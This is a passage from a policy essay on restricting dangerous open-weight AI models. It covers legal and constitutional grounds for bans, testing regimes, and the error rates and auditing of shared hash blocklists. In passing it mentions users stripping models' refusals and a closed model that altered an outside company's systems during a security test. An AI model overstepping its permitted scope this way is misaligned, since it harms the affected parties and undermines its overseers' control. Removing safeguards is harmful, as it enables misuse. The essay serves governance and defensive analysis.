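A legislature could define which models nobody may distribute and leave courts to apply the definition. It could copy the British offence and ban models that someone made or adapted for cybercrime. The version that Hugging Face removed might fall under this ban because of how its uploader advertised it. The test model would probably remain legal unless prosecutors found messages or other evidence that its maker intended it for cybercrime.

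The legislature could instead require a licence for any model above a certain level of ability. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) cites American precedents in aircraft certification, staged drug approval and rules for preventing nuclear accidents. Distributing either the test model or the original without a licence would then be illegal.

Responsibility for a refusal-removed model is also divided among the original developer, who gave it its abilities, the uploader, who removed the refusals, and the hub, which distributes it. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* argues that each rule should apply to whoever controls the decision it covers, and that governments should rarely take the much stronger step of blocking a release. By this reasoning, the law might punish the uploader and give the hub a narrower duty, such as removing files that an official body has named.

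| Ground | Who decides | What they mainly judge | Likely result for the test model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hub's own rules | The hub's moderators | The uploader's description | Stays up, as it did in November |
| Industry taxonomy | Member companies together | Ability and refusals | Listed, but the original GLM-5.3 may not be |
| Failed official assessment | A government institute | Ability on standard tests | Listed if GLM-5.3 fails |
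| Statute based on purpose | Legislature and courts | The maker's intentions | Legal without further evidence |
| Statute based on ability | Legislature and a licensing agency | Ability, against a legal limit | Illegal without a licence |

### The proposal to ban models that fail

MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, combines the last two grounds in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. MacCarthy thinks a general ban on open-weight models would be "a terrible idea" but that governments should test them like any other models and ban those that fail.

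The argument's premise is that ordinary use carries similar risks whether or not a model's weights are public. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a security test, and Meta planned to release the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should exempt the newer model from the same checks.

A common objection is that testing is pointless because users can remove an open model's safeguards within minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards, through fine-tuning or distillation. They can, but it is much harder, since the developer can close the accounts of people who try. To account for removable safeguards, testers would have to examine the model without them.

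The harder objection concerns enforcement. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who wrote that published weights "are shared globally in minutes", so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers while bad actors abroad downloaded the files anyway. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that gun control would leave only outlaws with guns. Governments ban guns, child pornography and copyright infringement even though some people still break these laws. Most people would look for a banned model on Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all companies that American law can reach. A ban would leave the model about as attractive to ordinary users as other goods on the dark web.

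The comparison shows that a ban can be worthwhile even if some people get around it, but it is a weaker guide to what should be banned. Nobody has a legitimate need for an abuse image, and copyright law removes pirated copies of a film while leaving the authorised one on sale. A ban on a model would leave no authorised copy, so defenders would lose it too. It would most easily deter ordinary companies, which are mostly not the users of concern. The strongest reason to expect a benefit is that casual offenders may not bother to find the file on the dark web.

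The timing of CAISI's assessments supports Peng. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and delayed the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published its assessment of that model on 17 September, about three weeks after the planned release. At the rate people were downloading OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a popular model would be downloaded about 2 million times in three weeks.

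An institute could finish sooner if it tested models before release, and Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that some developers would allow time for this. Z.ai was also giving selected security partners early access. But a developer that submitted its model for testing would probably not publish it if it failed, so the list would matter most for developers that refused to take part.

MacCarthy concedes that hubs and companies outside American jurisdiction are the real weakness, and proposes cooperation with China, whose police already work with American police against child abuse networks. He adds that requiring safety tests for access to the American market would give the United States more leverage with China. Without China's agreement, people could still download a banned model from Chinese hubs, and Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models.

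### American policy in late 2026

The US government has moved towards testing advanced models but has largely left out open-weight models. In June 2026 an executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The framework that followed in August covered only closed American models with leading hacking abilities and exempted American open-weight models, according to people familiar with it (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). MacCarthy understood it to leave out Chinese open-weight models as well, and attributed this to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association.

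The government's published framework has not settled the question. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, and called it a de facto licensing system. Two weeks earlier, the White House had announced another executive order and an accord with the industry. The vice president presented them as reflecting a preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

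The feared ban on Chinese models had not happened by then either. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported on 15 October that the US government had not put the models' developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign organisations. The government relied instead on bans on government purchases and support for domestic open-weight models, while companies such as Anthropic tried to stop others from distilling their models.

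On 15 November the Commerce Department's BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop foreign users from getting around export restrictions by renting advanced chips in other countries. The announcement does not mention model weights, but the rule could matter to a blocklist because the largest models need powerful servers. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

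As of early December 2026, no federal rule appears to require a hub to refuse a model because of its hacking ability. American hubs that listed such a model would be applying their own rules, and no official has declared that any open-weight model failed a test.

### What the First Amendment allows

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so a hub can refuse a model for almost any reason. The constitutional question arises if Congress bans models or officials press hubs to remove them.

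Lawyers disagree about whether weights count as speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly give instructions to machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* similarly argues that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Another essay in Lawfare argues instead that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech" because they are models of expression. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

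Bartholdi (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues from model outputs that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. Bartholdi also extends the right to editorial control, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), to developers' choices of training data and safeguards. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* accepts that a law on weights or outputs could be unconstitutional in some cases but denies that safety laws generally are. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections.

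The reason for a ban would probably matter as much as the legal status of weights. A law against distributing models that can write working exploits concerns what a program does, while a law against the model trained on hateful posts would concern the opinions in its output, which American courts protect strongly. A government-backed list would therefore be easier to defend in court if it included models only for their measured hacking or biological abilities.

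Officials can't avoid these limits by asking hubs to act voluntarily. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the commission could not ban books. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court confirmed that officials may try to persuade private companies to suppress speech but may not coerce them into it. Such claims can be hard to prove, however. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court rejected a suit over federal pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs had not shown that the pressure caused the removals they complained about.

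CAISI could therefore publish its test results and let hubs draw their own conclusions. A list that officials sent to hubs while hinting at penalties would be much more like the one in Rhode Island, at least if courts treated weights as speech. MacCarthy describes the existing review of closed models as "voluntary in name only", because companies that refuse risk export controls or other penalties. If the government asked hubs to adopt a blocklist on the same terms, an uploader with a dated record of the request and the removal would have a better case than the plaintiffs in *Murthy*.

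## How many wrong blocks would a shared list make, and who could correct them?

A hub that uses a shared list will sometimes block the wrong model, whatever the grounds for listing. Suppose a student fine-tunes a small open-weight model to summarise contracts, and a hub refuses the upload because of the list. The hub's software may have wrongly matched the file to a listed model, or someone may have put a harmless model on the list. Better tests reduce matching errors, but listing errors need a procedure for finding and removing bad entries.

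### How often would the software be wrong?

modelDNA, the lineage tool by Bin Adil and Aamir, made no false match among 107 pairs of unrelated models. If the tool wrongly matched 2.8% of unrelated pairs, it would still get through 107 of them without a mistake about one time in 20. Statisticians have a shortcut called the rule of three: after *n* trials with no errors, the highest plausible error rate is about 3/*n*, and 3/107 is 2.8%. Hugging Face had about 2.9 million repositories at the time, so a rate of 2.8% would mean some 81,000 wrong flags.

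The true rate could be far lower than this upper limit. But the rule assumes independent trials, and all 107 pairs came from the same 21 models, so the real limit is probably somewhat higher. Bin Adil and Aamir ask readers to treat the result as "no errors at this scale".

The image-adapter detector that Africa and colleagues built made no errors in 627 trials. That puts the upper limit on its error rate at about 0.5%, or roughly 300 of the 63,288 adapters they surveyed. They suggest using the detector's confidence to decide which adapters people should review first, which is sensible given that uncertainty.

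Even a much better test can produce mostly wrong flags when its targets are rare. Suppose that 500 of the 2.9 million repositories hold altered versions of listed models, and that a test finds 95% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everything else. It would produce 475 correct flags and about 2,900 wrong ones, so only about one flag in seven would be correct. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates.

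| False positive rate | Wrong flags | Share of all flags that are right | Error-free trials needed to support the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 81,000 | 0.6% | 107 |
| 1% | 29,000 | 1.6% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,900 | 14% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 290 | 62% | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 29 | 94% | 300,000 |

A hub would compare each upload with every entry on the list, so with 100 listed models, a false-match rate of 0.001% per comparison becomes about 0.1% per upload.

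A larger test would show the hub how accurate the software is and where to set the threshold. Bin Adil and Aamir had planned to test 300 pairs, which could support an error rate of 1% at best. Computing the fingerprints is easy, but confirming that two models are unrelated is slow because somebody has to check the developers' own documents. A useful test would also need harmless models made from the same base as a listed model, which the 107 pairs left out.

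Human review would help more quickly. At half an hour each, the 3,375 flags would take one moderator about a year to review. After that, 3,000 uploads a day would bring about three wrong flags daily. If reviewers upheld 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones, the hub would rightly block 451 models but still wrongly block 145. It could also ask every flagged model 300 dangerous questions, at about $0.40 a model or around $1,350 in total. Those answers would matter more than the model's lineage, because a model related to a dangerous one can itself be harmless.

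Exact hashes avoid this problem almost entirely. If a hub compared 20 million files with a million SHA-256 hashes, the chance of even one accidental match would be less than one in 10^63.

This holds only while nobody can deliberately produce two files with the same code. Researchers have done so for MD5, one of the cryptographic hashes on NCMEC's list. According to *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability*, a US government security team told users in 2008 to stop using MD5 for any purpose. Someone could create a harmless file and a dangerous one with the same MD5 code, and listing the dangerous file would then also block the harmless one. A list of weights should therefore rely on SHA-256.

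### When the entry itself is wrong

Exact matching repeats any mistake in the list. In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating someone, drawn in the style of the national police crest. Sixteen months later Meta's software removed it because it matched an image in one of the company's internal banks of banned pictures.

The Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that Meta had been wrong to add the cartoon to its bank of banned images, because the cartoon broke none of Meta's rules. Meta's software had removed copies across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but Meta restored only their posts and left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board.

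A shared list would make such a mistake harder to notice. If those 215 appeals had been spread evenly over GIFCT's 39 members, each would have received five or six. The organisation running the list would have to collect appeals from every member to see the pattern.

A harmful item can have harmless parts, and hashing those parts can cause wrong blocks. In 2023 attackers offered Discord users rewards for posting a particular picture of a teenager eating popcorn at a computer, and users who posted it automatically lost their accounts. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* explains that the picture apparently came from the harmless opening of a video whose later part counted as CSAM, and that Discord's staff had hashed the opening too. The same kind of mistake could happen with model repositories, because they often include standard files, such as the tokenizer that splits text into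 word pieces. If someone hashed every file in a dangerous model's repository, the list could block thousands of models that use the same tokenizer.

Companies reverse some of their decisions about child sexual exploitation, though the figures are hard to compare. In 2023, Meta reversed 3.1% of its content removals, Microsoft reversed 1.1% of its account terminations, and Pinterest reversed 12.8%. These figures cover every method of detection and leave out users who never appealed. Concentrix's audit checked the entries on NCMEC's list directly and found a far lower error rate.

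#### Copied and planted entries

Antivirus companies have shown how quickly a false entry can spread among organisations that trust each other. Around 2010 Kaspersky made 20 clean files, added a fake detection for ten of them and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal, where competitors could see its verdicts. Ten days later, up to 14 other companies detected the ten files as malicious, according to Kaspersky's Securelist article *On the way to better testing*. Kaspersky attributed some detections to over-sensitive software, but thought copying had clearly influenced the results.

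Its Russian competitor Dr.Web ran a similar experiment. Dr.Web's chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and told the laboratory they were clean. Seven products flagged them at once, and half did within a week.

Others may have used the same weakness for sabotage. In 2015 Reuters cited anonymous former employees who accused Kaspersky of tricking rivals' products into flagging good files. Its chief executive strongly denied this. Kaspersky Lab (2015) said it was one of the victims when an unknown party uploaded bad files to VirusTotal in 2012 and caused a series of false detections. Antivirus companies met privately in Berlin in 2013 to agree on a response, but did not establish who was responsible.

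AI companies that helped to run a list of weights would face the same temptation.

### A secret list and an auditable one

On some networks, a hash is enough to get a file, even though nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash itself. The InterPlanetary File System (IPFS), a network of roughly 30,000 computers that store and pass on files, gives each file an address computed from its contents. Anyone who has the address can request the file without knowing which computer holds it, so a leaked list of these addresses would work as a catalogue of dangerous models. A list of plain SHA-256 hashes would be less directly useful on IPFS, which splits a large file into blocks and builds the address from the blocks' hashes, but people could still look up the SHA-256 hashes in public indexes of model files.

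Protocol Labs, the largest contributor to IPFS, has tried to publish a blocklist without creating a catalogue of what it blocks. Since 2021 it has kept a public list called badbits, which it uses to filter its gateways, the websites through which ordinary browsers reach IPFS. Each entry is a hash of a blocked address. *Content blocking*, the documentation for a program that applies such lists, describes this double hashing as a way "to block without revealing them". A gateway hashes each address a user requests and checks whether the result is on the list.

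Double hashing hid almost none of the addresses on the list. In *Guardians of the Galaxy*, Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues (2024) collected about a billion addresses from requests passing through the network, hashed them and compared the results with the list, which recovered 411,522 addresses, or 99.98% of the entries. Double hashing hides an address only from someone who has never seen it. Model hubs publish their files' hashes, so anyone could recover the entries of a double-hashed list of public models in the same way, with far less effort.

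Outsiders can't check a secret list. Even badbits is hard to check, because it gives no reason for any entry. Sokoto and colleagues had access to takedown emails and other records, but still needed a language model to guess the category of about half of the files they downloaded. They estimated that 88% were copyright-protected material and that well under 1% were terrorist content or CSAM. This isn't a misuse of badbits, since Protocol Labs accepts takedown requests of every kind. But a list of dangerous weights could also drift toward copyright enforcement if developers used it to suppress unlicensed copies of their models, and only someone able to see the reasons for its entries would notice.

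Some arrangements allow partial checking of a secret list. NCMEC let Concentrix inspect everything, but Concentrix's moderators had to pass fingerprint checks and work inside NCMEC's secure site. The public saw the result but not the entries. An auditor of model weights could work the same way, with access to the stored models and the test results.

*Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* suggests adding a Merkle tree to the list. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one code, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. If the operator publishes each new root, members can confirm that they all hold the same list, and nobody can change an old version unnoticed. The operator can prove that an entry was on a list of a million by revealing about 20 hashes. The paper also proposes that every query fail if the database does not match its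 published root, and that a third party be able to audit the contents. The root alone shows only that the list has not changed, so it would protect a wrong entry as well as a right one.

Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, go further, with methods for three tasks:

- Outside groups can certify that they approve a secret list.
- The operator can prove that a particular lawful file is not on it.
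- Users eventually learn if the system falsely matched their files.

Scheffler and colleagues designed these methods for encrypted services that look for child abuse images, but the second would suit model developers, who could ask for proof before releasing a model. The researchers accept that technology can't fully settle whether a list deserves trust.

Members could also search the list without holding a readable copy. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023) describes a protocol that lets a device query an encrypted list without seeing the entries or revealing its query. A hub would still learn which of its own files matched, but a break-in at one small hub would not expose the whole list.

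### Getting a model off the list

Once the student's upload fails, the hub should tell them which entry it matched, whether the match was exact or approximate, and how to appeal. Many systems do much less. For example, the IPFS software described in *Content blocking* returns an error without giving the reason. Someone trying to evade the list already learns from the refused upload that a particular version is on it, so the notice doesn't give that away.

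Whoever hears the appeal will need evidence, so the operator should keep a secure copy of the listed model, the tests that led to the listing, the name of the member that proposed it and the date. The performers who sued Meta had no such record.

For approximate matches, the student should also receive the similarity scores. Bin Adil and Aamir expected their results to end up in disputes, so modelDNA words its verdicts as statistical consistency with a parent model, never as an accusation, and shows the scores of unrelated models beside each result. Anyone can repeat a comparison with the public tool and the same version of its database, but in the dispute over Huawei's Pangu model, no neutral party could rerun the analysis. A hub that kept its detector private to make evasion harder could give an independent reviewer access instead.

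The reviewer should not work for the hub or for the member that proposed the entry. If the student disputes the match, a second test could settle that in hours. The review would take longer if the student accepted the match but argued that the listed model was not dangerous, because someone would have to test the model again and perhaps reconsider the criteria.

Existing lists give some idea of reasonable deadlines. NCMEC took less than five business days to act on its audit. Meta reported in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, that it identifies within 48 hours items that receive many appeals in some established banks. It was also extending an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses an entry after a small number of successful appeals until someone reviews it again.

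A deadline also needs a rule for what happens when reviewers miss it. Letting the entry lapse protects the uploader, but someone could get a dangerous model unblocked by flooding the reviewers with appeals. One compromise would be to keep blocking exact matches and unblock approximate ones, which are much more likely to be errors.

A successful appeal should correct the entry and every decision based on it. The operator could tell members about withdrawn entries, as NCMEC does, and ask each member to confirm that it has deleted its copy of the entry, restored the files and lifted any penalties on the uploaders. Meta puts wrongly banned pictures in "ignore" banks so that its software does not remove them again.

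The operator should also publish how many entries it withdraws and why. Meta refused the Board's request to publish error rates for its banks. It argued that the rates might confuse people without context, since a later step can correct an earlier mistake. This argument is weaker for a shared list because the operator doesn't control the later steps.

To guard against planted entries, the list's operator would need to have each entry checked before it goes live. Sharov advised antivirus companies to analyse every file themselves. If every member of a weights list did this, each would need a copy of the dangerous model, and the main benefit of sharing hashes is that they don't. Two independent testers could confirm each entry instead. The operator could also compare each proposed entry with a collection of popular lawful models, as good antivirus companies do with clean files, and delay any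 that matched. If members signed their entries, the others could trace a false one to the member who submitted it and recheck that member's other entries.

### Recording trusted models instead

Some developers already do the reverse of blocklisting and mark their own files as authentic. A developer hashes a model's files and signs the list of hashes with a secret cryptographic key, so users can check that their files are the ones the developer released. OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source software security, runs a model-signing project that supports models of any size and format. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its catalogue this way since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

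Storing secret keys for years is risky, so the project can also use Sigstore, a set of tools that replaces them. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the developer's software logs in with an existing identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log, where a company can spot a model that a rogue insider signed in its name.

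Signing would have helped with the repository that imitated an OpenAI release in May 2026, provided that OpenAI signed its models and users checked the signatures. But a signature does not show whether a model is dangerous, because someone who removes a model's refusals can validly sign the result. Public logs are still useful because they let anyone audit the signatures on malicious files (Google, 2025). A hub that found one bad model could look for others with the same signer.

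A signature also no longer applies once someone changes the file. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that every transformation requires new hashes and a new signature. Quantized copies therefore need their own signatures, and these copies usually come from someone other than the original developer.

In principle, a third party could check such a copy by quantizing the signed original again and comparing the results. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) looked at the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, and 198 contained usable files. None of these recorded enough information for this check. The GGUF format has no field for the compiler and processor settings, and small differences in how processors round numbers can change the resulting file.

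Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild files from four repositories that did disclose their other inputs. Following the published descriptions, they reproduced none of the common 4-bit files. After they worked out the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact precision of each table, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on one type of processor and five of eight on another.

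This result also makes it harder to list quantized versions of a dangerous model in advance, since the operator would have to guess each uploader's settings. One possible fix is a compiler setting that gave identical files on every platform tested and barely affected quality. If makers of quantized models adopted it and published their recipes, hubs could confirm that a file was a faithful copy of an approved model and skip further tests.

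Watermarks are also easily lost. Casper and colleagues cite evaluations in which current watermarks for generated content could become undetectable after the model was quantized, merged or pruned.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments keep national registries of the most advanced models, and that developers be required to register a model before releasing it. Each entry would describe the model's size, training data, computing power, security and test results, and developers would update it twice a year. Those who failed to register would face fines based on their turnover. The paper compares these registries with the registers that governments keep of drugs, chemicals and products containing nuclear material.

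Companies that use advanced models would have to check that each one was on the register. A hub could make the same check and question a powerful model whose developer had never registered it. But McKernon and colleagues deliberately leave out any licensing requirement, so registering a model would not mean that anyone had approved it. Z.ai, for example, could register GLM-5.3 and still publish it.

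| What a user uploads | Hash list | Signature check | Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy of a listed model | Blocks it | Passes if the maker signed it | Passes if registered |
| Altered file posing as a known developer's release | Misses it unless listed | Catches it if the developer signs its models | Misses it |
| Refusal-removed model signed by its maker | Misses it until listed | Passes | Probably misses it |
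| Powerful new model from an unregistered developer | Misses it until listed | Passes if signed | Catches it |
| Student's contract model | Passes unless wrongly listed | Passes if signed | Too small to need registering |

A hub could also refuse every file that lacked a trusted signature or a registration. This would stop many dangerous files that no list contains, but it would block most harmless ones, since few uploaders sign their models and developers of small models would have no reason to register them. The student would then have to prove that the contract model was safe before anyone could download it.
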